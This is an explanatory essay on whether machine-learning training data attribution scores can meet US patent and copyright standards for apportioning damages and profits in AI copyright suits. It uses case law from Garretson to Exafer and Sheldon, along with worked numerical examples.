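# Can training data attribution meet the standards courts use for apportionment?

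## What apportionment is and what training data attribution measures

Apportionment is the step in a lawsuit where a court decides how much of a product's value or profit is due to what the defendant infringed or took. Training data attribution is a family of machine learning methods that estimate how much particular training data affected an AI model or one of its outputs. Courts have apportioned value and profit for well over a century, while attribution for modern neural networks is about a decade old. Researchers did not design it for use in court.

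Suppose a publisher proves that an AI company unlawfully copied 400 of its novels and trained a chatbot on them. The chatbot brought in $1 billion last year, and the publisher asks for a share. It will not get the whole billion, because the revenue also depended on other things. The company trained the chatbot on web pages, computer code and other publishers' books as well. It also designed the model, paid for the computing hardware, and built an app and a brand. So the judge or jury has to find how much of the $1 billion the company earned because of the 400 novels.

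The company's accounts do not contain that number. A crude way to estimate it is to divide the revenue by each source's share of the training text. If the novels make up one part in 100,000 of the text, their share is $10,000. But this method values a page of a novel the same as a page of spam, and it credits all the revenue to data and none to the engineers. An expert's attribution scores seem better because they measure how much difference each source made to the model. That is close to what the court asked for, but the scores measure model behavior, and the court needs a dollar amount.

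What the figure should measure depends on the remedy. Damages, in the strict sense, compensate the publisher for its own losses, such as sales lost to the chatbot. An award of profits takes from the company what it gained by infringing. A royalty is a price for permission, usually a percentage of revenue or an amount per unit, and a court can award one based on what the two sides would have agreed on. The three amounts can differ greatly for the same novels, since a chatbot might earn a good deal from books whose sales it never reduced.

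US copyright law also lets an owner choose statutory damages, a sum per work within limits Congress set, without having to trace any revenue. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI want damages per article and assert 10.8 million works. OpenAI disputes the per-article measure (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). With millions of works at stake, some plaintiffs may never need attribution.

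### The counterfactual behind a score

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is 0.693 for a token given a probability of 50% and 0.916 for a token given 40%. The software then computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The software adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next stretch of text.

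A novel is not stored separately in the finished model, because training on it adjusted the same parameters as training on everything else. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe weights as storing statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a form quite unlike a database, though for some works those relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the text, which is called memorization. Nobody can measure how much of the model the publisher's books occupy. Attribution researchers instead ask a counterfactual question: what would the model do if it had been trained without this data?

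The most direct version is the leave-one-out effect. Write θ̂ for the parameters that come out of training on all the data, and θ̂₋z for those that come out of training on everything except one unit z. Let f be the behavior of interest, for example the loss on a passage. The effect of z is

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂).

If removing one novel raises the loss on some token from 0.693 to 0.916, the effect is 0.223, and the novel helped the model predict that token. A negative effect means the model would have done better without the novel. Retraining a commercial model 400 times to get 400 such numbers is not feasible, so researchers estimate them, most often with an influence function, a formula that needs gradients and curvature but no retraining. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. The survey also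 covers methods that average a unit's contribution over many subsets of the data, follow the model through its training, or fit a simpler model to predict what retraining would do. These methods can give different answers because they do not all estimate the same quantity.

The expert first has to choose f, and the choice can decide the result. The 400 novels may look important if the model is scored on passages of romantic fiction, but worthless if it is scored on arithmetic. Loss is a popular choice because it is easy to compute, but customers do not buy low loss, and the expert will have to explain how the chosen behavior relates to why customers pay.

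### What to remove

The expert also has to choose the unit of attribution, which is whatever receives a score: a token, a document, a work, a creator's catalog or a whole dataset. Deng and colleagues report that the vast majority of research assigns scores to individual training samples. For a language model, a sample is often a slice of a document, whereas copyright law deals with works and publishers think in terms of catalogs. Researchers who need a score for a group often add up the scores of its members. This assumes that the effect of removing 400 novels together equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which may well be false.

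A real case illustrates the difficulty. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for legal research that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo posed a legal question and answered it with four to six passages from judicial opinions. The memo writers framed their questions using thousands of Westlaw headnotes, the short statements of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write above each opinion. The trial judge found infringement of 2,243 headnotes.

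An expert could test the search engine "without the headnotes" in two ways. One is to delete every memo that used a headnote, but that also removes passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The other is to keep the memos and have someone write new questions, which is closer to what ROSS could lawfully have done. The two experiments would produce different search engines and different scores. If each headnote matched one memo, a simple count would attribute about 9% of the training set to the headnotes, but there is no reason to expect either experiment to produce that figure.

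News articles raise the same problem. Copyright protects a reporter's prose but not the facts in it. Experts told Law360 (*News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*) that news organizations must show either that chatbots use their prose rather than the facts, or that AI training dilutes the market for human journalism. Deleting an article from the training data removes both the prose and the facts, so using an ordinary leave-one-out score would credit the publisher for both. An expert could instead replace each article with a bare restatement of its facts and measure only the difference. This comparison is sounder but takes much more work.

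### Similarity and membership

Similarity search ranks training texts by how much they resemble an output, which is useful evidence of copying. In the ROSS case, the trial judge did something like it by hand. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose text closely resembled the memo questions. The judge compared the headnote, question and opinion for each, and kept the 2,243 where the question was so similar to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. These comparisons don't show how much the copying improved the search engine. Resemblance can also be a misleading guide to a text's influence. A chatbot's sentence may match a novel because both quote the Bible, while a grammar textbook may have improved every sentence the chatbot writes without resembling any of them.

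Membership means whether a work was in the training set. A developer's records can settle it, and so can extraction, which means getting the model to output a long passage of the work. The publisher in the opening example needs proof of membership to win at all, but that proof doesn't help determine the share, since all 400 novels were in the training set and so was the page of spam. Counts of copied output don't give a share either. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly one in 830,000. This is a serious point against claims about outputs, but it doesn't show how much the model learned about writing from the articles.

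Researchers use "attribution" broadly. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) lists text similarity alongside influence functions as ways to attribute an output to training data, and uses "attribution" for any acknowledgment that a model in some way used a work. Deng and colleagues put similarity methods in a leftover category. An expert can thus call a similarity score "attribution" in good faith. A judge can ask the expert what a model retrained without the work would have to do for the score to be correct. If the expert has no answer, the score does not estimate a counterfactual. Wührl and colleagues consider attribution for language models largely unsolved, and add that commercial services do not disclose the training data that attribution requires.

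### Where the lawsuits stand

A court apportions an award only after it has found the defendant liable, and most AI cases have not reached that stage. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending suits alleging infringement by generative AI. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight more AI copyright suits filed that month. The main defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. If training is fair use, it does not infringe, so there is no award to divide.

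In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for the developer on whether AI training was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge analyzed training on books separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. He did not excuse the storage, and Anthropic later settled over it for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs lost largely because they had not built a record of market harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions are limited to the records before those judges.

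If, as in *Bartz*, the wrong lies in keeping pirated copies and not in training on them, the natural comparison may be with the same model trained on copies the company bought. That model would behave identically, so there would be no difference for an attribution score to measure.

Thomson Reuters fared better on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair. It was the first federal appellate decision on AI training. ROSS set out to compete with Westlaw, and its engine returned existing passages rather than generating text. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The appeal covered only originality and fair use, so the court did not discuss what ROSS owes.

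The case to watch is *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, including those that the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* brought in 2023. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US Department of Justice has urged him to find that training is fair use, but he has not yet ruled.

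Much of the argument there is about market dilution, a theory a court first set out in *Kadrey*. The theory is that the fourth factor should favor copyright owners because AI-generated works crowd human-written ones out of the market, even when no single output copies anything. At least 44 of the 56 briefs address it, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Kang's own organization, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition", while the Association of American Publishers warns of lost revenue from a flood of AI-generated books. Evidence has been hard to obtain. In October Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books displace human-written ones, after OpenAI alleged that a funding conflict had not been disclosed. The study's author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike, according to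 Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*.

The law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, objects that individual rights fit poorly with such a collective harm. The same objection applies to damages. If a model trained on millions of works floods the market with novels and publishers lose sales, each publisher would still have to show which part of the loss its own books caused. Sag also calls licensing at internet scale impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, told Stein that robust markets for training licenses already exist. If the Alliance is right, courts will have real prices to start from and will rely less on attribution.

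No court appears to have ruled yet on an apportionment based on attribution scores. An expert who offers one must first identify the legal question, because lost sales, the infringer's profits and a royalty require different numbers. The expert must then obtain access to the model and its training data, compute the scores, test them for error, check that they reflect causation, and convert them into a sum of money. The testimony must also meet the rule for admitting expert evidence.

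## How patent courts separate the value of one part from the whole

Lawyers arguing over the value of training data are likely to look to patent law, where judges have long had to price one part of a complicated product. The training data suits described so far are copyright suits, so patent rules do not bind the judges, who can borrow them only by analogy.

A US patent owner who proves infringement recovers damages "adequate to compensate for the infringement", and at least a reasonable royalty for the infringer's use of the invention. Most disputes over apportionment are about that royalty.

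### From a mop head to the smallest salable unit

The leading case is *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a patent on a better way to move and fasten the clamp of a mop head. Nothing else about the mop head was new. The patent owner proved what his mop heads cost and sold for, and claimed the difference as damages. He offered no evidence of how much of that margin came from the clamp, so the Court left him with nominal damages, a token sum. Justice Field held that a patent owner must either separate the value of the patented feature from that of the rest, using evidence that is "reliable and tangible, and not conjectural or speculative", or prove with equally good evidence that the value of the whole machine is due to the patented feature.

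That alternative is now called the entire market value rule. It allows a whole product's revenue to be the royalty base only if the patented feature drives demand for the product. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in US patent cases, applies the rule strictly. In *LaserDynamics, Inc. v. Quanta Computer, Inc* (2012), the defendant made laptops, and the patent covered a way for a disc drive to tell what kind of disc was in it. The law firm Fenwick, in *Federal Circuit on Entire Market Value Rule*, explains that the feature has to be what motivates the purchase, and that being "required" or "important" is not enough. The rule would therefore not be satisfied even if buyers at the time insisted on a working disc drive, as they may well have. Whether a feature motivates the purchase is mostly a question for economists. Ngo (2026), in *Understanding the Entire Market Value Rule*, notes that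 phrases such as "driver of demand" are not inherently legal and depend on consumer choice and product differentiation.

Few features pass that test, so courts usually need a smaller base than the whole product. In *Cornell University v. Hewlett-Packard Company*, heard in the Northern District of New York, Cornell owned a patent on a way for a computer processor to issue several instructions at once and out of order. A jury applied a 0.8% royalty to about $23 billion of Hewlett-Packard's revenue and awarded Cornell over $184 million, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Patent Reform In Action* (2009). Much of that revenue came from components that Hewlett-Packard argued were unrelated to the invention. Judge Randall Rader looked for the smallest thing Hewlett-Packard could sell that used the invention, and chose the processor. He cut the award to $53 million, as Anderson (2009) reported in *HP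 Damages Ruling May Be Good News for Other Tech Firms*, which at the same 0.8% rate implies a base of about $6.6 billion.

In *LaserDynamics* the Federal Circuit adopted the general rule that the royalty base should be the smallest salable patent-practicing unit (SSPPU), meaning the smallest product or component that someone can sell and that uses the invention. For the laptops in that case, the unit was the disc drive. The entire market value rule is a narrow exception.

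Even a small unit can contain a lot that the patent owner did not invent. A processor with a patented feature also does arithmetic and moves data. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that a patent owner may have to apportion further within the smallest salable unit. Six months earlier, Power Integrations, a chip company, had won a verdict with a royalty calculation that stopped at that unit. The trial judge granted Fairchild a new trial because of *VirnetX*, as the Federal Circuit recounted in *Power Integrations, Inc. v. Fairchild Semiconductor* (2018).

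### Base times rate

The expert then multiplies the royalty base by the royalty rate. Suppose a company sells 2 million security cameras at $200 each, for revenue of $400 million. Each camera contains an $8 chip, and a video-compression circuit on the chip infringes a patent. An engineer finds that the circuit saves the company 80 cents of memory per camera. An economist concludes that the patent owner and the company would have split the saving evenly, which makes the royalty 40 cents per camera, or $800,000 in all.

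The choice of base doesn't change the total royalty if the rate is correct. Forty cents is 0.2% of the camera's price, and 0.2% of $400 million is $800,000. Forty cents is also 5% of the chip's value, and 5% of the $16 million that the chips are worth together is $800,000.

If jurors find 0.2% implausibly small and round it up to 1%, the award on the camera base is $4 million, or $2 per camera for a circuit that saves 80 cents. If they make a similar mistake on the chip base and choose 6% instead of 5%, the award is $960,000. An expert must still justify the rate on the chip base, because the chip also focuses the lens and detects motion. Applying a customary 10% royalty for camera chips would credit the patent owner with other people's circuits. To satisfy *VirnetX*, the 5% has to come from evidence about the compression circuit alone.

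*Brief of Professor Charles Duan as Amicus Curiae* (2026) defends the SSPPU on psychological grounds. It cites an experiment in which people estimated the fraction of white dots in patterns of black and white dots. When the true fraction was below 1%, they often overestimated it by a factor of ten to fifty. Duan argues that jurors would do the same with tiny royalty rates, and that a large revenue figure would also pull their estimates upward. The Federal Circuit raised a similar concern in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), writing that a product's total revenue "cannot help but skew the damages horizon for the jury".

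Others think the choice of royalty base matters less. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the Federal Circuit remarked that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with using the whole product's value, since a lower royalty rate could compensate. The dot experiment is some evidence against this, but its subjects were not jurors and had not heard days of testimony about the right fraction. It is better evidence that jurors would err upward than of how large their error would be.

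### What earlier licenses can prove

An expert can sometimes rely on an earlier license instead of dividing up the product. If two companies have negotiated a license for a similar patent in a similar product, they presumably argued about how much the patent mattered compared with the rest of the product, and the rate they agreed on reflects the outcome. Lawyers call this built-in apportionment. Duan treats it as an exception to the SSPPU rule, citing the Federal Circuit's 2015 decision in *CSIRO v. Cisco*. It works only if the earlier license is comparable, so the expert has to account for differences in the technology, the parties and the terms.

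Companies often license patents in bulk, and many experts fail to separate the value of the patents in suit from that of the others. In *Jiaxing v. CH Lighting*, decided in July 2025, the damages expert relied on licenses that covered whole portfolios. The Federal Circuit vacated a $14 million award and told the trial judge to reexamine how the expert had apportioned those licenses, according to Crouch (2025), in *Federal Circuit Extends EcoFactor Framework to Patent Damages Apportionment in Jiaxing Decision*. (*EcoFactor v. Google* is a 2025 decision of the full court on the reliability of damages experts.) The law firm White & Case, in *Federal Circuit says where expert evidence is insufficient*, describes the same mistake by an expert for the patent owner Rex Medical. He relied on a lump sum that another company had paid for the patents in suit together with other patents and applications,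 and devoted a single paragraph of his report to apportionment. The trial judge excluded his testimony and reduced the damages to a nominal sum, as had happened to the owner of the mop patent, and the Federal Circuit affirmed.

Excluding a damages expert doesn't always keep the award down. Comparative Patent Remedies' *The $5.72 Billion Jury Award in Taction v. Apple* (2026) describes a case about the vibrating parts of iPhones and Apple Watches. The trial judge excluded both the royalty in Taction's main comparable license and the testimony of its damages expert, because neither separated out the value of the patents in the case. Taction went to trial anyway, with testimony that the fluid needed to implement its invention in another company's product cost about 20 cents per unit, which Taction argued was a minimum. In September 2026 the jury awarded $5.72 billion, the largest patent award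 in US history. At 20 cents per device, that award would cover more than 28 billion devices, so the jurors must have used a far higher figure. Awards of this size rarely survive later motions and appeals intact.

English courts, which can order a patent infringer to hand over its profits, also rely on licenses. In *Lufthansa v. Astronics* (2026), the defendants proposed four ways to apportion their profits: counting patents, comparing component costs, tracing the causal effects of the patent and of other factors, and using an earlier license. Tracing causal effects is the closest to training data attribution, but the judge used the license. Lufthansa objected on appeal that a royalty gives a patent owner only part of an invention's benefit, whereas an award of profits should capture all of it. Lord Justice Arnold accepted that an owner typically receives 25% to 50% of the expected benefit,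 but still considered the royalty a fair guide to the patent's relative importance "in the absence of any better guide" (Comparative Patent Remedies, *Lufthansa v. Astronics*, 2026). Lufthansa might have won an upward adjustment if it had asked for one at trial.

### The Georgia-Pacific factors

When there is no established price, US courts ask what royalty a willing patent owner and a willing licensee would have negotiated just before the infringement began. To decide this, they use fifteen factors that the Southern District of New York listed in *Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. United States Plywood Corporation* (1970).

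Factors 1, 2 and 12 are about prices: what others have paid for this patent, what the licensee pays for comparable ones, and what share of profit or price is customary in the business. Four more concern the bargain: the scope of the license (3), the owner's policy on licensing (4), whether the parties compete (5) and how long the patent and the license last (7). Factors 6 and 8 cover commercial success, including the invention's effect on sales of other products. Factor 14 is expert opinion, and factor 15 is the hypothetical negotiation.

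The other four factors require technical evidence. Factor 9 is the invention's advantage over older ways of getting the same result. In the camera example, the court would compare the patented circuit with the best compression method the company was free to use, not with a camera that cannot compress video. Factor 10 covers the nature of the invention and its benefits to users, and factor 11 covers how much the infringer used the invention. If most owners of the camera never switch compression on, factor 11 lowers the royalty.

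Under Factor 13, the court apportions profit by considering how much to credit to the invention, as opposed to unpatented elements, the manufacturing process, business risks, and significant features or improvements that the infringer added. An engineer can help with some of this, for example by measuring how much memory the circuit saves. But no laboratory test shows how much of the profit compensated the company for the risk that the camera would not sell. The court therefore needs both an engineer and an economist, and the economist's figure depends on the engineer's.

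Critics say that a list this long constrains very little, because the factors have no set weights and an expert can discuss all fifteen and then name almost any number. The judge in *Georgia-Pacific* acknowledged that "there is no formula" for ranking the factors or converting them into money. He also called the willing-buyer rule "more a statement of approach than a tool of analysis". The parties agreed on the legal principles, but the infringer proposed a royalty of $1.50 to $3 per thousand square feet of plywood and the patent owner wanted at least $50. The judge chose $50, for a total of $800,000, and the appeals court modified his award before affirming it in *Georgia-Pacific Corp. v. United States Plywood Corp* (1971).

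Defenders reply that the factors were only a checklist of relevant evidence, and that two real negotiators would also consider prices, alternatives and expected profits without a formula for combining them. The hypothetical negotiation also sets some limits, because the licensee must keep a reasonable profit and both sides are assumed to know all the pertinent facts. Judges also screen the evidence. Until *Uniloc*, experts routinely started by giving the patent owner 25% of the profit, then adjusted that share up or down. The Federal Circuit rejected this rule of thumb because the 25% had no connection to the facts of any particular case. According to *Damages Done*, *EcoFactor* and *Jiaxing* have since reaffirmed that damages theories need evidence and that experts must apportion. This defense is convincing about what evidence a jury hears but, as the Taction verdict shows, less convincing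 about the amount of damages.

### Exafer and the unaccused product

In the recent patent case closest to training data attribution, Exafer accused two features of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, of infringing its two patents on directing traffic through computer networks. Microsoft's customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical servers, by the hour. Exafer did not claim that the virtual machines infringed, but its damages expert used virtual machine hours as the royalty base.

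The Federal Circuit's *Exafer Ltd v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026) sets out the calculation. The accused features reduced the work that Azure's processors had to do, which freed capacity for more virtual machines. One internal Microsoft estimate put the improvement from the first feature at 300%, and Exafer's technical expert attributed about a third of that to the patents. An internal presentation showed a 50% improvement from the second feature, and he attributed all of it to the patents. He concluded that the first feature let Microsoft offer 100% more virtual machine hours and the second 50% more. The damages expert combined these figures with the hours Microsoft had supplied, the average price and the profit margin to calculate a benefit of $534.3 million, or 6.25 cents per hour.

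The trial judge excluded the damages expert for basing a royalty on virtual machines, which Exafer had not accused of infringement. He later entered judgment for Microsoft because Exafer had no other basis for a remedy. In March 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed the exclusion, holding that no rule forbids basing a royalty on an unaccused product and that Microsoft's own documents showed a causal connection between the features and the machines. The court compared the case to patents on manufacturing methods, where experts commonly use the finished product as the royalty base even though the patent covers only how it was made.

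In its *Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Microsoft argued that almost everything on a large platform has some causal connection to everything else, and that the law requires a more direct link between the royalty and the use of the invention. It pointed out that Exafer's damages expert knew of no document showing an actual increase in virtual machine hours. It also said that the features were rarely used and off by default, but that Exafer's technical expert had assumed every machine benefited all the time. In his brief supporting the petition, Duan warned that a chip also has a causal connection to the phone that contains it, so the ruling could let patent owners avoid the entire market value rule.

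The Federal Circuit denied the petition on July 27, 2026, without giving reasons. Its March ruling stood, and the case went back to the trial court in Texas. The Federal Circuit had allowed a jury to hear the $534.3 million figure but had not endorsed it. Microsoft's objection about actual use is strong, but it is partly an objection to the hypothetical negotiation itself. Companies bargain over the benefits they expect, and Microsoft's own forecasts are good evidence of what it expected.

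### Applying the patent tests to a chatbot

If a court borrowed the patent rules for the publisher whose 400 novels helped train a chatbot that earned $1 billion, *Garretson* would bar a claim that rested only on the chatbot's revenue and costs. The patent holder in that case proved the price of a mop but not how much of its value came from his improvement.

The entire market value rule would not help the publisher either. Customers don't subscribe to a general-purpose chatbot because its training data included these 400 novels. Under *LaserDynamics*, a part does not satisfy the rule just because the product requires it, so it is not enough that the chatbot could not exist without text. A publisher would have a stronger case against a small company that sold a chatbot for writing in one novelist's style and trained it on that novelist's books, because the books might be the reason people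 pay.

The SSPPU is harder to apply because at least four things could count as the unit. The table below uses invented values and assumes that the right royalty for the 400 novels is $100,000.

| Candidate unit | Invented value | Rate that gives $100,000 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | $1 billion | 0.01% | Includes the app, the brand and customer support |
| Access to the model alone | $200 million | 0.05% | Still includes the engineering and all the other data |
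| Training dataset | $50 million | 0.2% | The developer may never have sold it or put a price on it |
| License for one novel | $250 | 100% of 400 licenses | The price is already the royalty |

The model is probably the best match for the patent definition. Developers sell access to models without the chatbot app, much as a manufacturer can sell a processor without the server. Under *VirnetX*, though, the expert would have to apportion the model's value further, because the model also embodies other publishers' text and the engineers' work. A dataset is closer to what the developer copied, and companies buy and sell datasets, but chatbot customers never receive one. A license for a single novel isn't a component of anything, and an expert who knows its price has nothing left to apportion.

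The table also shows that using the SSPPU helps much less in the publisher's case than in the camera case. Changing the royalty base from the camera to the chip raised the rate from 0.2% to a familiar 5%, but changing it from the subscription to the dataset raises the rate only from 0.01% to 0.2%, which is still in the range where people in the dot experiment made large errors. Almost any single publisher's works are a tiny part of every unit that a developer could sell. An expert might do better to present the royalty in dollars per novel, although Duan warns that a dollar amount can also look too small beside a very large revenue figure.

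The publisher could also use *Exafer* to argue that the chatbot is the product of training on its books. The Federal Circuit accepts the finished product as a royalty base for patents on manufacturing methods, and the analogy between training and manufacturing is closer than the one between a novel and a chip. The publisher's experts would then follow the same steps as Exafer's. They might find an internal test in which the developer trained one small model with fiction and another without it, and users rated the first model's stories 6% higher. Attribution scores might credit the publisher's novels with a fiftieth of that gain. An economist would then have to show what the gain was worth.

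That last step is much weaker for the chatbot. Microsoft had a price for an hour of a virtual machine, and freeing up a processor lets it sell more hours. Story quality has no comparable price, so the economist would need evidence that better stories brought in or kept subscribers. A version of Microsoft's objection would also apply, because many subscribers use the chatbot for spreadsheets and never ask it for a story. A copyright judge is free to agree with Microsoft, because the Federal Circuit's patent rulings do not bind courts on copyright damages.

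Factor 13 translates well to machine learning. The unpatented elements correspond to the rest of the training data, the manufacturing process to the training run and the computers it needs, and the infringer's improvements to the design of the model and the app. Attribution scores mainly help separate the novels from the rest of the training data. An expert can divide each source's score by the total to get that source's share of the data's contribution, but someone else still has to estimate how much of the profit came from data at all. An expert who multiplied the $1 billion by the novels' share of the scores would leave out most of factor 13.

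Under factor 9, the developer would argue that it could have trained on other novels, either licensed or out of copyright. An ordinary leave-one-out score doesn't test that claim, because it compares the model with one trained on less data. To apply factor 9, the expert would have to replace the 400 novels with ones the developer could have used and measure the difference.

The analogy between training works and components fails because no part of the model belongs to a single novel. A camera company can remove a chip, see what stops working, and look up the price of a substitute, but a novel has no corresponding part to remove or price. The prices of a camera's parts also add up to its parts bill, while the leave-one-out effects of individual works don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole dataset. To get shares that do, the expert needs a method such as the data Shapley value.

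The hypothetical negotiation also poses a timing problem, because the publisher and the developer would have bargained before the model existed, when neither could have computed a score on it. Scores from the finished model are evidence of what the novels contributed, which bears on factor 11. But a developer deciding what to pay would have relied on small experiments and the prices of other data. Records of those experiments and prices may persuade a court more than a score computed years later for the lawsuit, just as Microsoft's internal estimates helped Exafer.

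Comparable licenses may be the most useful method to borrow from patent law. If the developer has paid other publishers for novels, built-in apportionment would let an expert start with those prices and ignore the chatbot's revenue. *Jiaxing* illustrates the difficulty. If a deal covered a publisher's whole archive and also the right to display new books in the chatbot's answers, the expert would have to split the fee. Attribution scores could help divide the training part of the fee among the works in the archive. This is easier than dividing the chatbot's revenue because the buyer and seller have already agreed on the total.

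## How copyright and trade secret courts divide profits and set license fees

Most training data suits are copyright suits, so judges will turn first to section 504 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which sets out what an infringer owes. The copyright owner may claim actual damages and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages instead.

Actual damages can include lost sales and the license fee that the infringer should have paid. A copyright owner may collect both damages and the infringer's profits, but not the same money twice. If a reader pays for a chatbot's stories instead of buying a novel, the publisher can claim the lost sale as damages, and the court must then leave that money out of the profits it awards.

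Statutory damages, which need no apportionment, ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. According to Congress's notes on the provision, reproduced in Customs Mobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, an infringer owes one award per work in a lawsuit, however many times it infringed. A developer sued for copying a novel to train ten models would therefore owe at most one award for that novel.

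Statutory damages for the publisher's 400 novels would be at least $300,000 and could reach $60 million. Dividing the chatbot's revenue by share of training text would assign the novels $10,000. Attribution scores would have to assign them more than thirty times that amount for an award of profits to exceed even the statutory minimum, and the developer could still deduct its expenses.

Attribution matters more to owners who cannot choose statutory damages. US law generally reserves these damages for works registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication, and few bloggers or amateur photographers register their work.

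### The two burdens under section 504(b)

A copyright owner who claims profits has "to present proof only of the infringer's gross revenue". The infringer then has to prove its deductible expenses and the part of the profit that came from factors other than the copyrighted work. Appeals courts have required the owner to show revenue that has a causal link to the infringement, so a publisher can't just submit a technology company's annual report, although the quoted wording, read literally, would allow it.

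In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the designer On Davis sued over a Gap advertisement in which a model wore his eye jewelry without his permission. Davis offered evidence that Gap's parent company had net sales of $1.668 billion during and shortly after the campaign, $146 million more than a year earlier. The Second Circuit held that this was not enough, because nothing tied those sales to his jewelry. Judge Pierre Leval compared Davis to a poet whose poem appears without permission in an anthology. The poet has to start from the publisher's revenue on the anthology, not on its cookbooks and textbooks, and the publisher then has to prove how much of the profit is due to the other poems.

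The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Polar Bear v. Timex* (2004), writing that a copyright owner must do more than "toss up an undifferentiated gross revenue number". Timex had licensed footage from a kayaking film to promote its watches, and kept using it after the license expired. A jury awarded the film's producer about $2.1 million of Timex's profits. The producer's expert had attributed 10% to 25% of sales at certain trade shows to the excitement the footage created at Timex's booth. The producer also claimed revenue from a joint promotion with a soft drink brand, and part of a price increase on a line of watches, arguing that the film had improved the brand's image. The court accepted the link to the trade shows and the promotion, rejected the price increase as speculation, and vacated the award.

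A chatbot trained on novels looks more like Leval's anthology than like Gap's jeans. The novels' publisher would present only the chatbot's revenue, not revenue from the developer's other businesses. But people who buy an anthology get a copy of the poem. If the only unlawful copies are those the developer made during training, chatbot customers pay for something made with those copies, and the developer will argue that its revenue is as indirect as Timex's. The publisher would then need evidence that the novels affected what customers paid for. Proof that the model memorized the novels would help, because a model that can output a novel comes closer to containing it.

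Who must offer attribution evidence therefore depends on the claim, and so does who loses if the evidence is weak.

| What the court has to decide | Who must prove it | Result if the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales or a lost license fee | Owner | The owner recovers little or nothing |
| Whether revenue is linked to the infringement | Owner | The owner gets no profits |
| How much profit came from other factors | Developer | The court resolves doubts for the owner |
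| Statutory damages | No division needed | The award does not depend on attribution |

A developer facing a claim for profits therefore has good reason to commission an attribution study itself. The publisher may only need to show that the study is unreliable. The two sides will first argue about expenses, though, because a developer whose deductible expenses exceed its revenue has no profits to divide, however much the novels contributed.

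### How judges arrived at a percentage

In the leading case on dividing copyright profits, MGM had negotiated to buy the rights to the play *Dishonored Lady* for $30,000. The deal fell through, but MGM copied from the play anyway in its film *Letty Lynton*, which made a net profit of $587,604.37. The trial judge thought the playwrights deserved at most 25% of the profit, but he awarded them all of it because he felt bound by an earlier decision.

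In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, Judge Learned Hand (1939) reduced the playwrights' share of the profits to one fifth. He admitted that the problem was strictly insoluble, because moviegoers had paid for the stars, the story, the director and the scenery all at once, and no common unit measures them. He disregarded the $30,000 price for the play, partly because it reflected how badly the playwrights needed the money, and partly because what a studio pays for each ingredient does not measure how many people it draws.

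That left the opinions of film producers and exhibitors, who put the play's contribution at between 5% and 12% of receipts and gave most of the credit to the stars, Joan Crawford and Robert Montgomery. The playwrights called no opposing witnesses. Hand then adjusted in MGM's favor because the basic plot came from a real murder trial and was free for anyone to use. But because MGM had copied deliberately, he credited it only for what it had bought, such as actors and sets, and not for its own reputation. He chose 20% because he wanted an award "which by no possibility shall be too small".

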